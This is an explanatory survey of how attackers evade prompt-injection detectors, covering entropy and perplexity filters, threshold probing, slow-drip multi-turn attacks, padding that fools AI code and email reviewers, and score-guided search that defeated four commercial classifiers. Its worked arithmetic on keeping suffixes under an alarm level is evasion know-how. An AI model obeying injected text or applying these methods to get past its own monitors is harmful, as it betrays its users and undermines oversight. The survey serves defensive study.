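# Adaptive attacks against prompt-injection detectors: entropy mimicry, boundary probing and slow-drip escalation

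## Prompt-injection detectors and attackers who know how they work

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. It works because the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents reach the model as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likens the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes data as if it were a command. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which dates the security concern to September 2022, points out that SQL injection mostly stays inside the database, while a prompt injection can reach whatever the application's privileges and tools can reach.

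Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a soup recipe, and the page's author has added a sentence telling any AI system to end its summary with a joke about penguins. The injection has worked if the summary ends with one. This is indirect injection, in which a third party plants text in something the model will read later. In direct injection, the attacker types text into the application that overrides the developer's instructions, for example to make a shop's support bot recommend a competitor. The penguin joke is harmless, but the same method can carry an instruction to forward the user's private mail. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, list a working exploit that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. They also note that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both conceded since late 2025 that prompt injection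 can at best be contained.

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, a confusion that software developer Simon Willison criticized in his 2024 post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, whereas in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim. Direct injection is harder to distinguish from jailbreaking because the user is the attacker in both. Damianakis and Psounis classify such cases by what the text tries to override. They call it a jailbreak if it targets the model's own safety training and an injection if it targets the instructions of an application or a user. One text can therefore be both, but a trick played on a model with no instructions to override is never an injection. Some detectors cover both attacks, including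 Meta's Prompt Guard, which gives a separate probability for each.

### Detectors, scores and thresholds

A detector is a component that scores an input, or a model's reaction to it, and flags suspected injections. Researchers have based detectors on very different kinds of evidence:

- Text-statistics detectors measure how predictable a text is, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and raise an alarm when the figures depart from a baseline for long enough, as in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026).
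- Fine-tuned classifiers are language models, usually small ones, that their makers have trained further on labelled attacks and harmless texts.
- A language model used as a judge gets a question in plain words, such as whether a document tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for.
- Known-answer tests, the idea behind *DataSentinel* (2025), give a model a small task with a secret answer alongside the suspicious text, and raise an alarm if the answer fails to appear.
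- Activation probes apply a simple classifier to the numbers inside a model as it processes the text; one design, which *AlignSentinel* (2026) uses for comparison, looks at how those numbers change when the untrusted text joins the user's prompt.
- Session monitors add up evidence over a whole conversation, or over the run of an agent (a model that acts through software tools).

Most of these detectors look for an instruction. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) observes that a document can also mislead a model with a false claim that contains no instruction, which leaves a known-answer test with nothing to detect. Such claims do not always work. The same paper cites an experiment in which planted comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

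Whatever evidence a detector uses, it normally outputs a number. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) treats this number as an estimated probability of attack, which other software then compares with a threshold, the lowest score that triggers an alarm. An attack that scores low therefore avoids the alarm, and the software that receives the score may also take it as positive evidence that the text is safe.

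A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its detection rate is the share of attacks it flags. Changing the threshold to catch more attacks also flags more harmless inputs, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), changing only the wording of a judge's prompt raised its detection rate for indirect injections from 11% to 93% and its false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

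AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures ranking, which *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates from the decision to allow or block. A detector can rank inputs well and still make poor decisions. For example, a detector that scores 1% of harmless texts above every attack and the other 99% below every attack has an AUROC of 0.99. But keeping its false-positive rate below 1% requires a threshold above every attack, so it catches none of them.

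Operators insist on low false-positive rates because attacks are rare. If a detector with a 1% false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate scans 100,000 harmless documents and 10 attacks, it raises 1,000 false alarms and 9 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Even if the false-positive rate fell to 0.1% with no loss of detection, which is an optimistic assumption, there would be 100 false alarms and 9 true ones. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious system commands, illustrates it with a medical test that has the same 1% false-positive rate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

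There is less agreement on how to respond. *PromptShield* (2025) concludes that a low false-positive rate matters more than catching every attack. According to the paper on system commands, extra false alarms are preferable to missed attacks, provided that human analysts can review them. That condition probably explains most of the disagreement. A security team has analysts, but when a detector automatically blocks documents before they reach an assistant, nobody reviews the alarms and each false one disrupts someone's work. Operators of such detectors will therefore tend to raise the detection threshold, and each increase makes it easier for an attack to stay below it.

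A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless texts it is given. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector whose F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) was above 0.98 on test data resembling its training data. But it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related subjects that they took from public collections. They chose those prompts to be difficult, so the figure is not an estimate of everyday performance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) excluded two published detectors because they flagged every passage of ordinary software documentation.

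### What the attacker can see and know

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a target model, and the same levels apply to a detector.

An attacker with full (white-box) access to a detector has its parameters and can compute which changes of wording would lower its score. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested an activation probe this way. Adding an optimised string of text cut the probe's detection rate from 100% to 48%, at a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, and the model still complied with the injection. The same string lowered a separate text classifier's detection rate only from 62.5% to 60%. The attack was therefore specific to the probe, and the attacker would have needed to start again, or optimise against both detectors, to get past the pair.

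An attacker who sees only the detector's scores can still change a text, resubmit it, and compare the new score with the old one. The difference shows whether the change helped and by how much, so the attacker can search for a text that evades detection without knowing how the detector works internally.

An attacker who can see only whether the detector flagged the text makes slower progress but can still succeed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives an example from a neighbouring field, in which a language model reviews security alerts and closes those it considers harmless. The model wrongly closed 19 of 46 real attacks with no help from the attacker. A second model then played the attacker on the other 27, adding text to the log fields an intruder controls and seeing only the verdict. It got 22% of them closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Repeated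 attempts leave traces, however, and the paper suggests treating these traces as a warning sign.

The three levels describe what a deployed system reveals, but an attacker may have access to more, because many detectors are free to download. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) considers an attacker who cannot query the deployed monitor but knows its algorithm, builds a copy and practises on that. If the monitor is public and contains no randomness or secret, the copy is exact, and any text that gets past the copy will also get past the original.

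Security researchers routinely assume that the attacker knows the design, a principle from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test should measure the strength of the defence, not the ignorance of the attacker. Designs also become known. In its developers' tests, spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, but they warned that an attacker who learns a fixed marking can imitate it. Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrets that are small and replaceable, like a cryptographic key. *DataSentinel* relies on one such secret, the answer to its hidden task.

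A fixed test set and an adaptive attack measure different things. A fixed set consists of attacks written earlier, often against other models, and they don't change in response to the detector's scores. Shire and Kim say they test this way, with an attacker who gets no feedback and never changes course. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence it faces. The two kinds of test can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations had found rates near zero for the majority of them.

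An attack described as "adaptive" may be adapted to the target model but not to the detector. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) replaced some failed attacks with what it calls adaptive variants, which were rewritten until the target model obeyed, but without seeing any detector scores. These attacks are non-adaptive by the definition in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, which counts attackers as adaptive only if they use knowledge of the monitor. Good results on these variants are weak evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who is trying to lower its score.

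### Mimicry, probing and slow drip

A detector scores one unit of text at a time, based on certain features, and compares each score with a threshold. Entropy mimicry exploits the features, boundary probing exploits the threshold, and slow-drip escalation exploits the scoring of each unit separately. These labels are descriptive and do not seem to be established terms. Researchers who study the attacks mostly use other names.

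Entropy mimicry means shaping an attack so that its statistics match those of ordinary text. Entropy here is the model's uncertainty about the next token. If p(v) is the probability that the model assigns to token v after the text so far, the entropy at that point is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. H is zero when the next token is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely. A detector that watches H, or the related measure perplexity (how surprising the actual tokens were on average), assumes that attacks look statistically odd. An attacker who knows this can look for one that does not.

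"Mimicry attack" is an old term in computer security. *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* credits it to Wagner, who used such an attack against a program that looked for unfamiliar sequences of system calls. The paper doubts the danger because a real intrusion produces many unfamiliar sequences and the attacker has to disguise every one. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) defines mimicry for Android malware as making malicious samples as similar as possible to harmless data. Retraining a detector on the imitations may not help. In *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), a study of manipulated images, the researchers trained a detector on mimicry examples and then attacked it, and its detection rate fell to 1.7% at 5% false positives. In work on language-model agents, the nearest phrase to "entropy mimicry" is "adversarial entropy injection,"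 from *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026), but it means making a set of attacks more varied so that monitors with fixed patterns miss them.

Boundary probing means querying a detector repeatedly to find inputs that fall just on its harmless side. It works even if the detector's features are secret, because the attacker needs only its answers. NIST describes the general technique under "decision-based attacks". The first of these, the Boundary Attack, took random steps along the boundary between two classes, and later methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. These results come from classifiers in general, not prompt-injection detectors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which does address prompt injection, calls an input that scores just under the threshold a "near-miss" and a series of them a "probing campaign". A detector that treats each input separately cannot distinguish such a campaign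 from a series of awkward but innocent requests. The paper proposes tracking near-misses for each sender and lowering the threshold for senders who produce too many.

In slow-drip escalation, the attacker spreads the attack over many turns or events so that each one stays below the detector's threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and twenty messages score 0.3 each, a detector that evaluates each message separately never raises an alarm. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) calls this "slow-burn" and studies whether adding up the scores can detect attacks that individual scores miss. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) uses "low-and-slow" for an attacker who extracts a secret in small pieces, and describes a trade-off in which lowering the risk of detection requires more queries.

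### Evasion and attack success

An attack evades the detector if its input passes, whether or not the target model then obeys it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack passes every defence in place and the model does what the attacker wants. If 90% of attempts pass the detector and the model obeys one in ten of those, the evasion rate is 90% and the attack success rate is 9%. Published attack success rates need checking because definitions differ. Shire and Kim, for instance, define attack success as evasion alone, which suits a test of the filter but does not measure harm.

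Evading a detector can conflict with manipulating the target model. The features that reveal an attack may also be the ones that make it work, so an attacker who softens the wording until the detector passes it may end up with text that the model ignores. *DataSentinel* takes this tradeoff into account in its own tests, where one adaptive attack gains stealth but may lose effectiveness. *AgentWatcher* (2026) includes both aims in the search, scoring each candidate by the average of its effect on the monitor and its effect on the target model. Malware researchers faced the same problem earlier. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), they ran disguised PDF files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to confirm that the files were still malicious.

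Injections often fail even without a detector. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public attack competitions achieved their objective. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, 800 of 2,000 attacks succeeded against the Qwen model and 569 of 2,000 against the Gemma model. An attack did not count as successful if the model only quoted, translated or refused the injected text. The paper reports AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks, because a detector may respond to the presence of an injection or to its effect. A detector that responds to effects should arguably give a low score to an injection that the model ignored.

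## Entropy and perplexity filters, and attacks written to read like ordinary text

Text-statistics detectors score a prompt by how predictable its text is, regardless of its meaning. They need little compute and no examples of attacks, and they worked well against the strange-looking attacks of 2023. Attackers then began to optimise for fluency as well, which removed most of the signal these detectors relied on.

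### Perplexity and next-token entropy

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surprise at position t is −log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token that actually comes next. It is small if the model gave that token a high probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over a text of T tokens:

PP = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ).

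A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a random draw from 20 equally likely tokens.

Next-token entropy, the H defined earlier, uses the same probabilities but does not depend on which token follows. Hₜ is its value at position t.

Entropy measures how many plausible continuations there were at a position, and surprise measures how unlikely the chosen token was, so the two can differ widely. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99% and ten others 0.1% each. The entropy is about 0.08, which is very low, but if one of the ten unlikely tokens turns up, its surprise is 6.9, which is very high.

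### From gibberish to fluent suffixes

Perplexity filters became popular as a defence against optimised suffixes, which are strings that an attacker appends to a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. The best-known method for generating them is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It repeatedly swaps tokens in a fixed-length string, using the target model's gradients to choose swaps that make a compliant answer more likely. This objective doesn't reward grammar, so the result tends to be a jumble of word fragments and punctuation with very high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas, and separately Jain and colleagues, studied perplexity filters as a defence, also in 2023, according to *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, by Mohammed Alshaalan and Miguel Rodrigues.

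A filter that averages over the whole prompt can miss even gibberish. Suppose an attacker appends 20 gibberish tokens with an average surprise of 9 to 200 ordinary tokens with an average surprise of 3. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises only from 20 to 35, and plenty of harmless text scores that high. Windowed perplexity avoids this by splitting the prompt into short windows and using the highest window's perplexity as the score. A window that covered exactly those 20 tokens would have a perplexity of about 8,100.

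Fluent attacks defeat filters that average perplexity over the whole prompt, and they weaken windowed filters too. AutoDAN writes its suffix from left to right, choosing each token both to make a harmful answer more likely and to keep the text readable. AdvPrompter trains a smaller language model to write the suffixes. BEAST uses beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most promising. All three methods get their feedback from language models and need none from a deployed detector. Keeping perplexity low is a general precaution against perplexity filters, so the attacks are adaptive towards these filters as a class but not towards any particular product.

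Keeping the text fluent limits the attacker's choice of tokens, though. The attacker has to use the expected token where the model is nearly certain of it, and can pick the token that does the most to break the target model only where many are plausible. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest this as the intuition behind their detector: an optimised suffix can have ordinary perplexity and still have higher next-token entropy, token after token, than the text before it.

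### CPD Online

Their detector, CPD Online (for change-point detection), treats the token entropies of a prompt as a time series and looks for a lasting upward shift. It takes its baseline from the system prompt, because that text stays the same for every request in a given deployment. The baseline has a center, μ, which is the median entropy of the system prompt's tokens, and a spread, σ, which is the median distance of those entropies from μ, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline.

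It then standardises the entropy at each token of the user's message:

Zₜ = (Hₜ − μ) / σ.

A value of 1 means that the model was one unit of spread less certain than is typical for the system prompt. The detector adds these values up with a CUSUM, a running sum that the statistician E. S. Page described in 1954 and that other researchers have since applied to the events of an agent's run:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), starting from W₀ = 0.

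The detector subtracts a constant k, called the slack, at every step, and the main experiments set it to 0. The detector raises an alarm at the first token where Wₜ reaches a threshold h. In ordinary text, the positive and negative values of Z roughly cancel, and the sum keeps falling back to zero. If a suffix raises the entropy even slightly at most tokens, the sum climbs. The last point where the sum reset to zero before the alarm also gives an estimate of where the suffix starts. The detector adds almost no computation because it uses probabilities that the model already computes when it processes the prompt.

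### How well it separates attacks from harmless prompts

The benchmark has 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request with an optimised suffix: 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST, and 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA, a separate method that recombines its best candidates as a genetic algorithm does. Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts from two public collections, one of them multilingual. They chose the harmless prompts so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST. Whole-prompt perplexity then had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models they used, which is about chance. This result follows from how they selected the prompts, so it confirms that the matching worked but doesn't show how perplexity would perform on ordinary traffic.

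They report most results as F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, and recall is another name for the detection rate. F1 is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only when both are. Its floor is not zero, however. When half the prompts are attacks, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 0.67. Whole-prompt perplexity scores exactly 0.67 on all six models. The results below are therefore better read as distances from 0.67.

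| Model | Perplexity, AUROC | Best windowed perplexity, F1 / AUROC | CPD Online, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

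CPD Online does clearly better than windowed perplexity on the two LLaMA models and the larger Qwen model. On Vicuna-7B, the two tie on F1, but CPD Online has a lower AUROC. CPD Online also holds up better when harmless text is unusual. To test this, the researchers replaced the harmless prompts with ones with up to three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks and recalibrated both detectors for each condition. CPD Online's average F1 stayed at about 0.82, while that of windowed perplexity fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

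These thresholds maximise F1 on a set that is half attacks, and an operator could not use them on real traffic. For a smaller test, the paper's appendix reports that CPD Online detected 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts. On the main benchmark, the published figures for LLaMA-2-7B imply a false-positive rate of a little over 20%. Either false-positive rate is far too high for a detector that blocks prompts on its own.

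Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore recommend the CUSUM detector as a first stage, and they tested it in front of LLaMA Guard, Meta's much slower safety classifier. If a prompt's CUSUM score is low, the system treats the prompt as harmless and doesn't call LLaMA Guard. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and lowered recall only from 0.85 to 0.82. The setup is risky against an adaptive attacker, because a prompt whose suffix keeps entropy low enough to pass the CUSUM check never reaches LLaMA Guard.

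In an ablation (an experiment that swaps out one component at a time) on LLaMA-2-7B, replacing a check of single tokens with the running sum raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 for entropy and from 0.73 to 0.87 for surprise. Accumulation mattered more than the choice of signal, and surprise, the quantity behind perplexity, was the better signal. The researchers kept entropy because they could take its baseline from the system prompt. Perplexity filters therefore seem to have failed more because they averaged surprise, or looked at one short window at a time, than because they measured the wrong thing.

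Some of the advantage of accumulation may also come from text length. A longer text has more chances to build up a high sum, and an attack in this benchmark is a request plus a suffix. The researchers matched the harmless prompts to the attacks on perplexity but apparently not on length. They report that on LLaMA-2-7B none of the alarms on attacks came before the suffix began. But the suffix is always at the end, where a detector that responded only to length would also raise its alarms.

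CPD Online's advantage over windowed perplexity also disappears on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, CPD Online averaged an F1 of 0.45 to 0.49, depending on how many families they included, against 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windowed filter. The mix of prompts probably explains much of the drop from 0.8, since a test with about 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts has an F1 floor of only 0.28, but it doesn't as easily explain why CPD Online lost its lead.

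### What a mimic would have to give up

The researchers' conference poster shows an alarm level of 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B with zero slack. Suppose a 150-token suffix exceeds the baseline by a constant 0.3 at every token. The sum reaches 0.3 × 150 = 45, and the alarm goes off at the 147th token. If the excess is only 0.2, the sum reaches 30 and the alarm doesn't go off. Real entropies vary from token to token, and the alarm level depends on the model and the system prompt, but the attacker must still keep length times average excess below the alarm level. In this example, that allows 219 tokens at an excess of 0.2 and 43 at an excess of 1.

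An attacker can keep the sum below the limit by writing a shorter suffix or by choosing more predictable wording. A shorter suffix leaves fewer tokens to optimise, and predictable wording leaves few of the fluent alternatives that fluent optimisation depends on. Predictable filler between the optimised parts would also lower the sum, since its Z values are negative, but it takes up space and may dilute the effect on the target model. On the poster, the sum rises abruptly for the benchmark's GCG suffixes and drifts up gradually for its fluent ones.

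A positive slack k suppresses false alarms from harmless text that drifts slightly above the baseline, but it also lets an attacker drift by the same amount indefinitely. If k is 0.3, a constant excess of 0.3 per token adds nothing to the score, however long the suffix is. In the paper's tests, raising k from 0 to 0.5 lowered F1 on every model, and on both Vicuna models F1 fell below that of windowed perplexity. Lowering k to −0.5 improved F1 on all six models, but text exactly at the baseline then adds 0.5 per token, so the score also rises with length.

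Intrusion detection researchers faced the same trade-off much earlier, when sceptics of Wagner's mimicry attack objected that an intruder would have to disguise every unfamiliar sequence of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system). A running sum also constrains the attacker, because small oddities add up, but the attacker can leave some in place as long as the total stays under the threshold.

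Nobody has measured how much this pressure hinders a determined attacker. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge in their impact statement that attackers may try to write suffixes that minimise entropy shifts. Their appendices vary the slack, the attack families and the perplexity of the harmless prompts, but include no attack of that kind. Some of the GCG suffixes are optimised to evade LLaMA Guard, but not CPD Online. The AUROC of 0.88 therefore measures detection only against attackers who don't know that the detector exists. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve other defences with adaptive attacks, so it would be surprising if the figure held against attackers who do know.

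The detector has a more basic limit against prompt injection. The benchmark's attacks are jailbreak suffixes at the end of a user's message, and the paper leaves indirect injection through documents and tool outputs to future work. An injection is often just a short, plainly worded sentence. If the penguin instruction from the soup recipe is 15 tokens long, it would have to exceed the baseline by an average of about 2.9 per token to set off an alarm at 43.9. There is no obvious reason an ordinary English sentence would do so, and its author would evade the detector without trying. The baseline is also a problem, because a web page or spreadsheet may differ from the system prompt even when it contains no attack. Operators also need access to token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

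### Entropy in the model's output

Other detectors measure the entropy of the model's response. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) looks for entropy that is unusually low rather than unusually high. It targets attacks that force a model to produce an exact string, such as a link, through either an injected instruction or a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted during training). A model that writes freely usually has several plausible next tokens, so its entropy fluctuates. When it copies a string dictated by an attacker, nearly all the probability goes to one token at each step, and the entropy falls close to zero and stays there, which the paper calls an "entropy lull".

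DualSentinel computes the entropy over the 20 likeliest tokens at each step and flags a lull when the recent average stays below 0.01, with little variation, for several steps in a row. Harmless answers can also have lulls, for instance when the model quotes a well-known phrase. DualSentinel therefore stops and reruns the request, preceded by an instruction to rephrase it creatively. A harmless request now yields different, freer text, while an injected command normally still takes effect and the lull returns. DualSentinel raises an alarm only if the lull returns. The second run cut the false-positive rate, which exceeded 14% without it, by at least half.

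Pang and colleagues report detection rates of 86% to 99% for four types of injection on Qwen2.5-14B, with a 3% false-positive rate, using a long target string and a standard set of instructions as the harmless traffic. On GPT-4o they tested two types and detected 96% and 100%, with 4.8% false positives. On LLaMA-2-13B the false-positive rate was 16%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its false positives as "near-zero". An ordinary perplexity filter did badly in the same tests. It flagged every harmless prompt on LLaMA-2-13B, and on Qwen2.5-14B it flagged 25% of one type of attack and 31% of the harmless prompts. Some of this reflects a poor setting, since Pang and colleagues gave the filter a single fixed threshold, but excessive strictness alone doesn't explain why it flagged harmless prompts more often than attacks at that threshold.

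The DualSentinel tests include no attacker who tries to avoid a lull, and some injections would not produce one anyway. If the instruction is to recommend a competitor or add a joke about penguins, the model can choose its own words instead of copying a fixed string. The signal suits attacks that depend on exact wording, such as those that insert a malicious link. Even then, short strings can be harder to detect. ConfGuard, a rival detector in the same tests, requires ten consecutive steps of near-certainty, and its detection rate fell to almost zero when the target string was only a few words long. DualSentinel handles short strings by also raising a flag if the answer ends during a lull. Its tests include short strings as the whole answer and longer strings at the end of a normal answer, but no short string inside a longer, freely worded answer.

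Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, treat unusually high uncertainty in a model's output as a sign of attack. They score only the first ten tokens of an answer, weighting each token's surprise by its importance to the meaning. On Llama-3-8B, answers to jailbreak prompts averaged 0.44, against 0.15 for harmless questions and 0.12 for plainly harmful requests, which the model refused with a stock phrase. This doesn't contradict the entropy lull, because a hijacked model is copying, while a jailbroken model is writing something its safety training discouraged and has no well-practised way to begin. The effect depends on safety training. On Vicuna, which has little of it, jailbreak answers scored slightly lower than harmless ones.

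Rubenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at the 75th percentile of harmless prompts, which by definition flags about a quarter of the harmless prompts used to set it. They list among their limitations the assumption that attackers will not optimise against entropy-based detection, and they warn that knowledge of the method could help attackers do so. A defender could check for both high and low entropy, but ordinary answers fall between the two, as would the answers produced by a successful mimicry attack.

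### Hiding an attack in harmless material

An attacker can also leave the malicious text unchanged and surround it with ordinary text. This padding works against any score that averages over the whole input, as in the 220-token example above. It works less well against a detector that uses the highest value of a CUSUM, because harmless text before the attack can't push the sum below zero and harmless text after it can't cancel an alarm. When the detector is a language model that reads the whole input and gives a verdict, no formula shows how much padding it can tolerate, so this has to be measured by experiment.

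Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes such an experiment. Cloudflare hosts small programs for customers on its network and uses language models to check them for abuse. In March 2026 its analysts found a script with thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, assuring any AI reviewer that the code was safe. They then inserted varying numbers of such comments into 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, and tested seven unnamed models on them in 18,400 calls.

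Adding too many comments backfired, and the models flagged 99% of the scripts in which comments made up more than a quarter of the file. When comments made up less than 1%, the average detection rate was 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for scripts without added comments. Cloudflare attributes this drop to a few reassurances swaying the model without looking suspicious. File size may explain part of the drop, because a given number of comments is a smaller share of a larger file, and the models did far worse on large files with or without comments. They caught nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, which were mostly legitimate library code.

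The size effect is the largest in the study, but it may not be due to size alone. Cloudflare added the comments itself, but the library code seems to have been in the scripts already, so the large and small files are different programs and may differ in other ways. The analysts also had to shorten 47 scripts to fit the models' input limits, and in those cases a model may never have received the malicious lines. An attacker benefits whether the model overlooks those lines or never receives them, but the first problem calls for reducing clutter and the second for reviewing the file in pieces. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the review and putting the functional code ahead of standard libraries.

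Email attackers have started to pad their messages too. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott describe two phishing emails that their employer, the email security company Sublime Security, intercepted in 2026. One hid the small print of a real Adidas newsletter at font size zero. The other contained a scene from an online romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, although neither text gives a model any instructions. Entropy mimicry is arguably a better description, since the newsletter and the fiction supply normal-looking statistics. Bertiger and Wescott think the attacker copied a newsletter that spam filters had already let through, so that a classifier would judge the new message by its resemblance to the old one.

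Sublime caught both emails. The signals included brand impersonation, suspicious links and a first-time sender, none of which the padding changed. The padding itself exposed the second email, because Sublime's automated analyst noted an irrelevant story in a supposed healthcare message. Attackers have to hide such padding from the human reader, and honest senders have little reason to hide long passages of fiction in an email.

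Wescott, asked whether the technique succeeds, told IT Brew, a news site for IT staff, "We did not see it work," but added that he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had counted a few dozen distinct cases that week. Scholten and Filar (2026), also writing for Sublime, report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection the company encounters is an attempt to get a harmless verdict out of AI security tools. A security company learns about the messages it catches and the ones customers report, so these figures would not include a padded email that fooled both the filter and the recipient.

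## Four text classifiers attacked with their own scores as feedback

An entropy detector has little to measure in an injection written in plain, fluent English. A fine-tuned classifier should do better, because it is trained on examples of what injections ask for. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested four such classifiers against attackers who could see the score each time they rewrote the attack. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models. PIGuard's developers also aimed to reduce false alarms. The fourth classifier, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google service.

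### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most successful attacks on language models as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each one by trying it on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the process that produces the next batch. GCG fits this pattern, as do attackers trained by reinforcement learning and people who try a prompt, read the reply and try again.

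The attacks on the four detectors used a search run by language models on the AgentDojo benchmark. In AgentDojo, an agent handles email, calendars, travel bookings and Slack messages, and some of the data its tools return contains an injection. In each scenario, the attacker wants the agent to take a particular action the user never asked for, such as emailing a stranger.

One language model, the mutator, receives the goal and a sample of earlier attempts with the feedback on each, and writes new versions. The attack software plants each version in the agent's data and runs the agent. The feedback includes the detector's confidence and verdict and the agent's output. A second language model grades the result from 1 to 10. A controller program stores the best attempts, deliberately keeps some variety among them, and passes a selection to the mutator. Each scenario was limited to 800 queries,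 though most searches levelled off after 100 to 200. The researchers tried two search algorithms and doubt that the choice matters much.

Since the grade depends on what the agent does, the results are attack success rates and not just evasion rates.

### Results for each detector

Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates above 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard, with Gemini-2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The table uses the figures from their appendix, which round to 90% for two of the detectors. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo.

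| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Harmless tasks completed, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

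The detectors added 8 to 33 queries to the median search on Gemini-2.5 Pro. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effort, but the increase is still small for an automated attacker.

Without any detector, GPT-5 Mini resists injections better than Gemini-2.5 Pro, and adding PromptGuard made no difference to the result. The 81% for Protect AI is higher than the undefended figure, probably because the researchers excluded some tasks for that detector only. In those tasks, the detector had mistaken the secret the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it, which made the attack impossible.

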